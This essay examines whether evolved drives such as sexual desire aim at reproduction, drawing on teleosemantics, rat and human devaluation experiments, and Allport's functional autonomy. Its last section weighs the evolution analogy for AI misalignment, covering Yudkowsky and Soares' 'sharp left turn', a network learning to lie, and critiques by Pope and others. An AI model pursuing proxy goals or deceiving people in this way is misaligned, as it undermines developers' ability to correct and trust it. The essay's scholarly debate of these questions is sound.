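Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a 1998 article, uses hunger as an example. When someone lifts a spoonful of food and all goes well, her arm moves, the spoon enters her mouth, the food reaches her stomach, she digests it, and she stays healthy, survives and reproduces. The first steps can't be what hunger is for, because they also depend on her beliefs. If she thought the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same hunger would make her walk there. The later steps depend on other organs, so failing to digest her dinner would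 not be a failure of her hunger.

Papineau concludes that hunger is for getting food into the stomach, a view close but not identical to Butler's. A patient fed through a tube has food in his stomach but may still long to eat a piece of toast. Neander's test seems to favour Butler, since a blocked throat can also keep food out of the stomach. Which effect in the series hunger is for is therefore open to dispute, but no reasonable answer is nearly as remote as having grandchildren.

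The theory allows for creatures that want reproductive success. Papineau imagines "super-brains", which want nothing else and work out the best means to it. A super-brain might want ice cream as a means, but would stop wanting it on learning that it was bad for reproduction. If a super-brain failed to reproduce as much as it could, its psychology would have failed at its own task. Papineau says he is not a super-brain, because he still drinks beer after discovering that it hinders his reproductive success. His explanation of why selection didn't make people super-brains is essentially the same as the economists', that the calculation would have been too hard.

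### Doubts about the near result

Papineau concedes in a note that his answer depends on which system one considers. A woman's belief that a man at a party is a possible sexual partner helps her satisfy her desire for sex. If one treats the belief as part of a larger system that leads to conception, it could count as a belief that he is a possible father. To get a definite answer, one has to insist that only the system of beliefs and desires matters.

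That restriction fits the question because whether contraception frustrates a woman's desire depends on what would count as success for the system that makes her plans. If her belief were about possible fathers, news of the man's vasectomy should make her give it up, but if she doesn't want children, the news is more likely to please her.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve the general problem of semantic indeterminacy. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that the content of some representations may be indeterminate, and compares this to vagueness. If sexual desire were indeterminate between sex and conception, there might be no fact about whether the pill frustrates it. But vague words also have clear cases. Even if it is unclear whether a person desires sex or closeness, it can be clear that she doesn't desire more copies of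 her genes.

Another of Papineau's examples seems at first to help Schopenhauer. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter from 1993, a woman keeps wanting to visit a spot in a park and doesn't know why. It might be for the flowers or the restful atmosphere. Papineau says she desires whichever effect of earlier visits made the desire persist. People can therefore be wrong or ignorant about what they want, and the woman of forty can't refute Schopenhauer just by saying she doesn't want children.

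The two cases differ, though, because the flowers and the quiet are alternatives, while sex and conception are stages of a single process. The history of her visits could show that only the flowers, or only the quiet, kept her coming back. But sex and conception both contributed to the spread of sexual desire, so the history of selection gives no reason to pick conception over sex as the object of that desire. It therefore can't show that people have a hidden wish to conceive.

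Many philosophers reject teleosemantics, which implies that an exact physical copy of a person, formed by chance a moment ago, would have no desires because it would have no history of selection. But rejecting the theory doesn't make it any more likely that the woman wants descendants. On one rival theory, a desire is for whatever makes it go away, and sexual desire usually subsides after sex whether or not anyone has conceived. On another, a desire is for whatever result makes the person more likely to repeat the behaviour. Sex can have this effect at once, whereas people don't learn about a conception for weeks. Papineau has objections to both theories (eating salted peanuts, for example, makes people want more), but both lead to the same conclusion as his on this point.

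Teleosemantics has more trouble with new wants, such as a wish to know whether the primes ever run out, which natural selection can't have favoured directly. Papineau thinks that learning is a kind of selection. *Learning and Selection* (2008) accepts this for a pigeon that pecks a button more and more often because pecking brings food, but argues that much human learning doesn't work that way. The philosopher Ruth Millikan suggests instead that such states derive their function from that of the mechanism that produces them. An interest in primes could then get its function from a general habit of finding things out, though neither proposal makes the interest a wish for descendants.

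### Purposes that are not the person's aims

Selection can favour a behaviour for a reason that the animal itself doesn't have. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food its foster parents bring. Selection favoured the behaviour for this benefit, but the chick doesn't need to know that. A human being can know the corresponding facts about herself, as the woman of forty may. She then believes that reproduction explains her drive, without making reproduction a goal.

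Millikan distinguishes less sharply between people's purposes and biological ones. *Varieties of Meaning*, Trakakis's review of her 2004 book, describes her example of the blink reflex, which has the purpose of keeping things out of the eye, though a person may consciously intend not to blink. Millikan argues that the reflex's purpose is as real as the person's intention, because purposes of every kind come from some form of selection. Most people would say that the reflex has a purpose only by analogy. On Millikan's view, a person has many purposes, and they can conflict, as when someone tries to keep her eye open for the optician.

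On this view, taking the pill is a similar conflict. In an article on function, Millikan also holds that the functions of conscious intentions coincide with their conscious contents, so the woman's decision to take the pill has the purpose of preventing conception. Her sexual desire has conception among its purposes. Both purposes belong to her in some sense, and the first keeps the second from being fulfilled while she takes the pill.

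It doesn't follow that she fails at something she wants. Smith, in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, answers Millikan by distinguishing proximate from ultimate explanation. Intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense and the brain mechanisms behind them in the ultimate sense, so an account of ultimate purpose can't replace an account of proximate purpose. This seems right even if Millikan is correct that both kinds originate in selection. The optician's patient fails in her intention if she blinks, and she may apologise. If she doesn't blink, the reflex has failed, but she has no cause for regret unless something gets into her eye.

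Millikan and Dennett disagree about how definite such purposes are. Dennett thinks there is often no fact about exactly what a trait was selected for, or exactly what a creature believes or wants. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that these uncertainties are local and that most of nature's purposes have fairly definite contents. The woman's case doesn't depend on who is right, because the purpose of her desire, however definite, needn't be one of her aims.

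In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes the interests of a person's genes from the goals of the person, whom he pictures as a robot that the genes built to carry them. The two usually coincide, since both do badly if the person starves. But they can conflict over contraception, which can serve a person's goals while producing no copies of her genes. Stanovich thinks people should put their own goals first in such conflicts. He is especially wary of quick, automatic responses because they are more closely tied than reflective ones to what used to spread genes. A patient who injects semaglutide to weaken her appetite is acting in line with his advice.

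Rebellion is a metaphor here, because genes have no wants. Their "interests" are just whatever would lead to more copies of them, so someone who uses contraception isn't disobeying anyone. Stanovich expects people to examine their goals critically, including those they picked up from others, and his distinction doesn't show that everything a person wants is worth having.

### What contraception defeats

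If sexual desire is for sex rather than reproduction, a woman who has sex using contraception satisfies it. Contraception prevents the effect for which selection favoured the desire, but she has lost nothing she wanted, so she has no failure to notice, hide from herself or regret.

If sexual desire is for conception, a woman who has sex when she cannot conceive fails each time to get something she wants, and so does a man who has had a vasectomy. This view has consequences that are hard to accept. A couple who conceived by in vitro fertilisation would have satisfied their sexual desire without touching each other. A man who donated sperm might satisfy his years later, when a stranger became pregnant, without ever hearing about it. His desire would count as satisfied even if he spent that evening wishing he had somebody to sleep with.

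## Evolved drives compared with instrumental goals that have hardened

The old saver and the woman of forty both keep doing something that no longer has the result it once had. He used to save to have a comfortable retirement, whereas she never had sex to have descendants. This difference lies in their pasts, so it may be hard to see in their current behavior. By contrast, a man's hurrying to catch a train is a *live* instrumental goal, because it still depends on the end it serves.

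| | Live instrumental goal (hurrying to a train) | Hardened instrumental goal (the old saver's thrift) | Evolved drive (the woman's sexual desire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent ever hold the further end? | Yes, and he still does | Yes, in the past | No |
| Did the pursuit depend on a belief? | Yes | Yes, at first | No |
| What happens when the link is cut? | It continues until he finds out | It continues | It continues |
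| What happens when the agent learns of the cut? | It stops, perhaps after a delay | It continues | It continues |
| Can a substitute replace it? | Yes, anything that gets him there | No | Not one that brings only the further effect |
| Does the agent protect it from change? | Only while it is useful | Perhaps | It varies |

The man would happily take a taxi instead of walking. The saver would keep saving even if the state guaranteed him the same comfort for life. The woman would not accept artificial insemination in place of sex, since it offers only pregnancy, which she doesn't want.

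How much reason an agent has to protect a goal from change depends less on where the goal came from than on how far into the future it extends. Hunger is a desire to eat now, and people pay for GLP-1 drugs to weaken it. But a saver who wants a large sum in ten years has a reason to refuse a drug that would make him generous, because he might then give the money away.

The only clear differences between the saver and the woman are therefore in the first two rows, which concern their histories. Experiments with rats help show what kind of history matters.

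### Spoiling the reward and breaking the link

According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, psychologists call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its result and the animal wants that result when it chooses. These conditions are close to what a live instrumental goal requires. Experiments test for them by changing how much the animal wants the result or whether the action produces it.

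The classic experiments on changing what an animal wants are in Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and got another kind free. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food, by letting them eat that food and then injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

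The rats were pressing the lever at least partly for the food. No food arrived during the test, so they could not discover there that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they remembered about the lever with their new dislike of the food. The rats in the comparison group had been just as ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats met the two foods on separate days or alternately in one session.

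Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found, in the early 1990s, that rats made ill once after drinking sugar solution kept pressing a lever for it as much as before, unless they had tasted it again before the test. Similarly, a person who was ill after eating oysters might order them again a month later and realise only at the first mouthful that she can't stand them. Robert Rescorla, however, reported that rats pressed less even without another taste.

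The disagreement may come from how close the action is to the reward. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session in which these actions earned sugar solution, eight rats immediately received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had associated the sugar with illness performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first just as often.

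In a second experiment, all the rats became ill right after the sugar, and half of them then tasted it again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues think the action nearest the reward responds to a more automatic expectation of it, while the earlier action depends on what the animal has learned from experience about how good the reward is. The rats in Rescorla's apparatus did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever was the last step.

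The table therefore separates cutting a link from learning that it has been cut. A rat can keep working for a reward it would now reject because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the reward. Its work is still a means to that reward. When Balleine and colleagues let the rats from the first experiment earn the sugar again, those with the aversion soon did less of both actions.

The other kind of experiment leaves the reward as attractive as ever but makes the action useless for getting it. After an animal has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenters start to deliver the food whether or not it presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives the typical result, which is that the animal becomes less likely to press. Psychologists measure the link by

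Δ*P* = *P*(reward | action) − *P*(reward | no action),

and the experiment reduces Δ*P* to zero, or close to it.

In *Updating of action–outcome associations is prevented by inactivation of the posterior pedunculopontine*, rats learned over about eleven sessions to press a lever that delivered food once every twenty presses on average. When the food no longer depended on pressing, normal rats pressed significantly less by the third session than in the first, but rats with a small region of the brainstem silenced by a drug showed no significant change. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a design in which two levers earned different foods. The experimenters gave the rats one food without requiring a press but still made them press for the other. This let them compare the two levers in the same animal, which is useful since a rat that was just tired or full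 would press both less.

### Actions that repetition has made stubborn

Rats that have pressed a lever for food for long enough may keep pressing it after experimenters have spoiled the food. Psychologists call this pressing a habit. On the usual theory, the sight of the lever now triggers the action directly, without any thought of the result.

This looks like a laboratory model of hardening, because an action that used to depend on an end no longer does. But an action can also be insensitive to its end early in training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with sixteen sessions of training pressed less once the food had lost its value, and rats with thirty-one sessions did not, as the theory predicts. Rats with only two or eight sessions did not press less either. A researcher who tested only at eight sessions could have mistaken this early insensitivity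 for a long-standing habit.

Such habits are much harder to produce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised a key press for three days kept pressing for a snack after they had just eaten enough of it to be sick of it, whereas people with one day of practice pressed less. Others have struggled to repeat this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to induce habits in people by extra training.

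Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of the apparent habits in these studies were not habits. Participants received the snacks only at the end, so someone who was full could sensibly keep earning them for later. In their own experiment with 107 students, the researchers replaced the snacks with money and then turned one of the rewards into a loss. Most students adjusted, and training for three days rather than one made no difference. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Reanalysing data from two earlier studies, the researchers again found that people persisted more if the procedure had done little to make the reward less appealing to them.

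Breaking the link between responding and reward gives similar results. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which people could respond once a second to a shape on a screen. During training, a response brought coins 60 per cent of the time and doing nothing never did. In the test, a response still brought coins 60 per cent of the time, but doing nothing brought them 90 per cent, so Δ*P*, the difference between the two probabilities, fell from 0.6 to −0.3.

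In the first experiment, fifty students practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for only six. Before the test, they responded to the well-practised shape in about 90 per cent of the available seconds and to the other shape in 88 per cent. In the test, the rule changed so that they would have earned most by not responding at all, and these rates fell to 38 and 36 per cent. Four times as much practice therefore made almost no difference. Those who kept responding were not necessarily acting from habit, because participants differed widely in whether they recognised that the rule had changed.

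*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes some evidence on the other side, from a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to a loss of value. Even there, the people who played most were more likely to remain goal-directed. Three days in a laboratory is also very short compared with forty years of saving. So the experiments can't show that human means never harden, but they suggest that people usually drop a means quite readily once they understand that it is useless.

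None of these experiments was designed to detect a new want, either. A man who drives to his old office by mistake has a habit, and he turns round as soon as he notices. The old saver keeps saving, finding another bank if his closes and learning about index-linked bonds if inflation rises. Taking new steps towards something is a sign that a person wants it, whereas a habit only repeats old steps in familiar surroundings. A hardened goal in the strong sense, a means that has become a final end, should both survive the loss of its original purpose and be able to guide new plans.

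### Why vasectomy cannot settle the matter

A vasectomy resembles both kinds of experiment. Most of the men no longer want to conceive, just as the rats no longer wanted the food. Sex also no longer makes conception more likely, so Δ*P* is close to zero. Normal rats began to give up within three sessions, but the men in the Bavarian studies still wanted sex years after their operations.

The persistence of a man's desire counts against the idea that it is still a means to fatherhood. It doesn't distinguish a means that hardened long ago from something he always wanted for itself, because both would persist. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking the three possibilities equally likely, and expects desire to persist with a probability of 0.1 if it is still a means and 0.9 if it is either of the others. When it persists, the probability that it was still a means falls from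 a third to about 5 per cent, and the other two rise to about 47 per cent each. Seeing the same result in a hundred more men would still leave those two equally likely.

One way to tell an evolved drive from an instrumental goal that has hardened is to find out whether the want or the belief came first. If a boy had strong sexual feelings before he had any idea where babies come from, he can't have acquired them as a means to having babies. The same reasoning applies to newborns' interest in patterns, which Berlyne used as evidence about curiosity. When the belief came first, that is weaker evidence that the want came from it. Many children now learn the facts of reproduction years before puberty, but it doesn't follow that they later reason their way from those facts to sexual desire.

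It is more informative to ask whether the want ever changed with the belief. The saver's thrift presumably did. If a rich uncle had promised him a pension when he was thirty, he would have saved less, and he can probably remember good news about money making him more relaxed about spending it. For sexual desire, the comparable question is whether it used to weaken whenever a person thought conception impossible, for instance during a pregnancy, and later stopped doing so. A want has hardened if it once changed with the belief and no longer does, but if it never did, it was never a means. The rats with two, eight, sixteen and thirty-one sessions of training show why one needs to look at several points in a want's history.

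Such a test has to distinguish wanting sex from deciding to have it. A couple trying for a baby may have sex on a Tuesday because an ovulation strip indicates that it is the right day, although both would rather sleep. Their decision is still a means to conception, and it depends entirely on their belief about the calendar. They would not make that effort on Friday, even though they may want each other more then. People can therefore have sex for two reasons, and facts about fertility can change only one of them.

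Nobody seems to have tracked people's sexual desire from its beginning to see whether it was ever sensitive to beliefs about conception in the way thrift is sensitive to beliefs about money. But it very likely never was, given what is known about its mechanism, including its collapse in many men whose testosterone is suppressed.

### Allport's account of adult motives

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adult motives normally develop by hardening. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he opposed psychologists who traced all human behavior to a few inborn urges. William McDougall, for example, held that only instincts could be prime movers, so that a collector of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist and a mother all drew on the parental instinct. Psychoanalysts similarly traced motives to sex. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, as a tree grows out of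 a seed, but no longer depend on them. "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional," he wrote, and he called this independence functional autonomy.

In one of his examples, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a musician practises because somebody has insulted his playing, and long after he is safe from insults he loves his instrument more than anything else. A craftsman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when customers no longer pay for careful work. A student takes a course because it is compulsory or at a convenient hour, and may end up absorbed in the subject for life.

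He also cited experimental evidence. Rats that had learned a long, difficult route to a goal kept using it for a while after learning a short, easy one. In another experiment, a researcher coated rats' ears with collodion, an irritating liquid that dries to a film. A month later, when no irritation remained, the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than usual. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

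Most of this evidence is about habits. The rats did not necessarily want to take the long way round, just as the man driving to his old office on a Saturday doesn't want to go there. The sailor is a better case, since he may rearrange his life to get back to the sea. But he may have enjoyed the sea for itself from his first voyage, and work only brought him to it. The student may likewise have met a subject that would have interested him however he had come across it. In such cases a means leads someone to a new final end without becoming one itself.

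Allport's story of a mother has the same difficulty. She has a child unwillingly and at first looks after it only because she fears the neighbours or the law. With practice she comes to love the child, and she stands by him as a grown man even though he has disgraced her and spends her money. Allport thought her practical motives had given way to an autonomous one. But attachment to a child after birth looks like an evolved drive that starts to work when a parent and child spend time together. On this reading, fear kept her near the child long enough for the drive to start, and no motive need have hardened. Allport also suggested that curiosity, if it is not an instinct, must be an acquired sentiment that has become independent. The behaviour of newborns makes it unlikely that curiosity is acquired.

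The miser, Allport's version of the old saver, fits the theory better. He learned to be thrifty out of necessity, and he has become even thriftier since the necessity passed. But if he lies awake worrying that he will die poor, he is still saving for security and is mistaken about how much he needs. Saving has hardened into a goal of its own only if he would continue after someone convinced him that he was safe.

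Allport expected objections from two sides. Behaviourists could say he had overlooked how easily one thing comes to remind people of another. For example, an angler who has fished in sunshine and a light wind may want to fish whenever such weather reaches the city. Allport thought this left too much to chance. People with a strong interest seek out whatever sustains it and overcome obstacles to get it, and a theory in which the weather has to prompt them doesn't explain that.

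McDougall's objection was harder to answer. If repeated means turn into motives, the skills people practise most should become their strongest motives. Everyone walks, talks and gets dressed, but these skills rarely become passions. Allport conceded that the objection applied to an earlier version of the theory by Robert Woodworth, in which any learned "mechanism" could become a drive. He proposed that only skills people are still perfecting can become drives. Someone learning to drive a car wants to drive all the time, but once she can do it without thinking, she drives to get to places. Scholarship and craftsmanship last as motives because people never finish perfecting them.

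This answer deals with getting dressed, but it creates two problems. First, it excludes Allport's best-known cases, because the ex-sailor and the city-dweller who misses his native hills aren't perfecting anything. Allport also admits in a footnote that some people enjoy walking or talking for its own sake. Second, it changes the theory. If unfinished skills attract people because they are unfinished, the attraction may come from a general interest in mastering things, of the kind that researchers now attribute to curiosity. The learner driver would then be applying an old drive to a new object. Allport was right that people's present motives need not serve the purposes from which they arose, but this is also true of motives that didn't arise by hardening.

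### Whether any goals are really final

The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further than Allport. He uses an analogy from evolution to argue that the distinction between instrumental and final (or "terminal") goals is itself confused.

The plant genes for chlorophyll are special only because they are entrenched. They hardly ever change because they came early, genes that arose later had to be compatible with them, and by now almost any replacement would break something that depends on them. It would be silly to call them "terminal" genes, the cargo that evolution exists to pass on, and to call other genes "instrumental" because they build bodies that help to pass on the cargo. Yet this division makes some correct predictions, such as that other genes will evolve in ways that help to spread the chlorophyll genes.

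Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. A child starts with a few early values and finds strategies for satisfying them. These strategies crystallise into goals, which lead to further strategies. We can describe the result by saying which goals have power over others and which would be easiest to replace, without supposing that some have a special quality of being final. On this view, the saver's thrift and his liking for soup differ in degree, and it would be a mistake to ask when his thrift became a final end.

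The most important objection readers have raised is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it does her no good, but someone who likes chocolate may go on liking it after learning that it is bad for her, because her liking doesn't need a supporting belief. An instrumental goal can therefore be mistaken when the belief behind it is false, and a liking for chocolate can't be mistaken in that way. The devaluation and contingency experiments measure this dependence on belief, so the distinction between instrumental and final goals has a meaning that doesn't rely on any hidden quality of finality.

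A second reply compares a mind to a company. The founders, like original goals, hire people to help them, those people hire others, and soon there are six layers of middle management. A subgoal is usually dropped when it no longer seems likely to help. Some subgoals are hard to drop and gain influence of their own, and occasionally one displaces an original goal. Yudkowsky similarly notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. This is consistent with the human experiments, in which most people stopped responding once they understood that a response had become useless.

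Ngo's account also predicts more hardening than we see. Many people spend forty years at a job they took for the money without coming to love it, and most are glad to stop when they retire with a good pension. The account also has trouble explaining why people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, before any strategy could have crystallised.

Ngo has a partial answer to the company comparison. He thinks a mind can't create a goal without making it final to some extent, just as a firm can't hire staff without giving them some influence over how it is run. One critic asked why a mind should need new goals when it can work out what to do from the ones it has. Another asked whether the founders would prevent the drift if they could do so without giving anything up. If they would, entrenchment is a defect of limited minds and not a reason to abandon the distinction between instrumental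 and final goals.

The experiments support a position between the two. The same lever press can be sensitive to its end after sixteen sessions and insensitive to it after thirty-one, so a pursuit can be instrumental for a time, and there may well be intermediate degrees. Ngo is right about that. But the difference in degree is still very large in ordinary cases like the supermarket trip and the liking for chocolate.

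His story also needs a starting point, because a child's early values can't all have crystallised from earlier strategies. Batali and Grundy argued that a learner needs at least one evaluation that it did not learn. Hunger is an obvious candidate, and sexual desire is another, although it arrives later. The story may explain how the old saver came to love saving, but it can't explain why the woman of forty wants sex, because her desire did not begin as a strategy for something else.

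### Losing every final end

Some agents might give up all their final ends, perhaps because they become convinced that nothing matters. Human beings are poor evidence about what such an agent would do. People have gone on eating, courting and competing with no concern for their genetic fitness, but they have not given up an end, because fitness was never one of their ends. They also still have many ends. The woman of forty wants sex, good food, her colleagues' respect and the answer to a number puzzle, and each of these gives her reasons to do other things, such as keeping her job.

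A nun who loses her faith would be a closer case, because she has lost an end that she held and had arranged her life around. She would probably stop praying for her salvation, since she was still doing that as a means to the lost end. For some weeks she might still wake at five out of habit. She might also find that she loves the singing for itself, whether it hardened into an end over the years or appealed to her from the start. She would still get hungry and miss her friends. What she did next would depend on these remaining wants, so her case would show how a person survives losing one very important end, but not all of them.

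An agent with a single end would be much more vulnerable to losing it. If Papineau's super-brain, which wants only reproductive success, stopped wanting that, it would have no reason to eat and no appetite to make it eat without one. It would keep going only if some of its means had already hardened. It would then want those means for their own sake, which would make them new final ends. An agent with no final ends therefore can't pursue hardened goals in the strong sense. It could at most have habits, which may keep it acting in familiar surroundings but give it no reason to find a way round an obstacle.

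The agent who is convinced that nothing matters is harder to classify, because her conviction is a judgement about value, and her wants may or may not respond to it. She may drop her plan to write a history of her village, since it probably depends on thinking that the history is worth writing, but she will still get hungry, because hunger doesn't depend on a judgement about value. If she is built like other people, she will therefore lose some of her ends and keep others, and she will still look both ways before crossing the road because she has to stay alive to pursue the ones she keeps. Even if she says that she has no final ends, her behaviour will show that she has several. If she is only fairly sure that nothing matters, she also has a reason to stay alive and keep some money in the bank in case she is wrong.

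An agent whose wants all came from its judgements about what is worthwhile would lose much more if it held the same conviction. The examples of contraception and ice cream don't show how such an agent would behave, because they involve wants that did not come from such judgements. The human case does support the claim that if an agent has wants that don't depend on its beliefs about value, a change in those beliefs need not stop it from acting.

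Wants can also disappear while the judgements stay the same. Hormone treatment for prostate cancer often takes away sexual desire, and GLP-1 drugs weaken appetite, but neither works by changing how much people think sex or food is worth. Apathy (a lasting loss of motivation) and anhedonia (a loss of interest in things or of pleasure from them) are psychiatric symptoms that affect wants more generally. A man with apathy may say that he loves his daughter, that he ought to ring her and that it would take two minutes, and still not ring her.

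Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, connect such disorders with the rat experiments. They describe impaired decision-making as a core feature of conditions ranging from depression to schizophrenia, and argue that symptoms that look quite different may come from faults in the same brain circuits, which link actions to results and results to their value. On this account, a patient could know what an action would bring and agree that it would be good, yet not be motivated to act.

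Depression often changes people's judgements too, so it is not a pure example. A depressed woman may believe her work is worthless and also be unable to start it, and it can be hard to say which came first. The man who doesn't ring his daughter is a clearer case, because he already thinks she matters and so arguing that she does could not help him.

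## What human drives can and cannot show about trained AI systems

Some AI researchers treat human drives as evidence about AI systems, though these are a very different kind of mind. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some criterion, such as how highly people rate its answers. Natural selection adjusted human ancestors in a roughly similar way, and it produced people who want food, sex and respect whether or not these lead to descendants. Training a system to give helpful answers might likewise produce one that wants something else that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

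### From contraception to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of this argument in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The same year his colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, made it his main analogy, and the two returned to it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five steps:

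1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors by a single criterion, their genetic fitness.
2. The minds it produced did not want fitness. They wanted things that usually went with it, such as food and sex.
3. When people became clever enough to change their surroundings, they got these things in ways that no longer raised fitness, for example by using contraception.
4. Training also adjusts a system according to its score on a criterion.
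5. A trained system may therefore want things that only went with its criterion during training, and may pursue them at the criterion's expense once it is capable enough to find new ways of getting them.

Soares describes apes that ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They couldn't reason about fitness, so they could not have done either for its sake. Their human descendants can reason about it, but they haven't started eating for the sake of fitness. Humans also invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

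Robin Hanson's summary of the book, in Overcoming Bias' *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, adds that ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception would have been very hard to predict from what selection favoured. This claim is too strong for ice cream, since people already liked the sugar and fat in it, but it is fair for an interest in prime numbers.

The fifth step is only that a trained system *may* want the wrong things. Yudkowsky and Soares believe much more strongly that a sufficiently capable system will want the wrong things by default and that this will be catastrophic. Sotala separated the two claims in the discussion under his essay on moths and fitness, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He accepts that a system's behaviour might drift some unknown distance from what its developers intended, but not that human history shows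 it will diverge disastrously.

A single case can show that something is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens. Suppose someone had no idea how often processes like natural selection produce minds that want something other than what the process selects for, and treated every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, one observed case would raise her estimate of the probability that the next process would produce such a mind from a half to two-thirds. Applying this estimate to AI assumes that natural selection and training are the same kind of process, and the estimate does not measure how much harm the wrong wants would do.

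Yudkowsky also argues for the strong claim without relying on evolution. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the beliefs. A system with the wrong goals gets no such correction if those goals lead to the right behaviour on every training example. Accurate beliefs also help with almost any goal, so many different kinds of training should push a system towards general competence, while nothing comparable pushes it towards the goal its developers intended. Soares therefore expects what he calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities at some point extend far beyond the situations in its training but its good behaviour does not.

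This is convincing for goals that don't affect behaviour during training. But many wrong goals do affect it, and raters or automatic tests will then mark the behaviour down. How many wrong goals would slip through depends on how varied and careful the training is, which human history can't show. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also considers the opposite claim, that good behaviour extends further than ability. He tries to reconcile the two claims, partly by looking at how closely people supervise a system and how much it does by itself, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

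### How selection differs from training

Critics of the argument point to several differences between selection and training, and some think training is more like learning within a lifetime than like selection.

| | Selection on human ancestors | Learning in one lifetime | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | The brain's connections | The network's parameters |
| Criterion | Genetic fitness | The brain's own reward signals | A score that developers choose |
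| Could the learner think about the criterion? | No | Partly | Yes, if it is a capable language model |
| What happens after the surroundings change | Selection continues over generations | Learning continues | Usually nothing, until developers retrain the model |

**Genes and parameters.** Genes only influence how a brain grows and learns, whereas training changes the network itself. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of a model's billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) would have improved the score, and shifts them accordingly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that no genome could specify an organism that reliably grows up wanting something as abstract as fitness. Selection's failure to produce one is therefore weak evidence about training. Developers would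 face a similar problem if they could choose only a network's general layout and learning settings and had to hope the right goals would follow, but no developer works that way.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, to which selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection added to the genome in a thousand generations. They suggest that the genome's limited space helped make people honest. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and genes for being a good friend were a simple way to achieve that. A complete guide to successful lying would not have fitted in the genome, but it could fit in a large network.

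*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar point about sympathy. People wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe, perhaps because they predict other people by imagining themselves in the same position. This shortcut works because all human brains are alike. An AI model has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn to predict people in some other way.

These replies give a reason not to expect human kindness to appear in a model by itself, although the history behind them is partly guesswork, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They don't show that training can't produce the wants developers aim for. Training can directly change parts of a mind that genes could only influence indirectly, and this difference weakens the argument from evolution on that question.

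Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that each person's brain learns anew within a lifetime. A forager and an office worker are therefore like two training runs of one design on different data, rather than one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Their different behavior doesn't show how a single trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

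Pope explains the sudden growth of human abilities in a similar way. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while selection makes one. Before culture, almost everything an individual learned was lost when it died. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than selection can add to the genome. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump in AI. He allows that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress by a different route.

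He also suggests a direct test of whether good behaviour survives gains in ability. Researchers could take any method of improving a model's behaviour and any technical advance, and see whether the advance makes the method less effective. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, and doesn't expect any of the 88 combinations to fail badly. Soares could reply that these are ordinary improvements, and that his concern is a system far more capable than any of them would produce.

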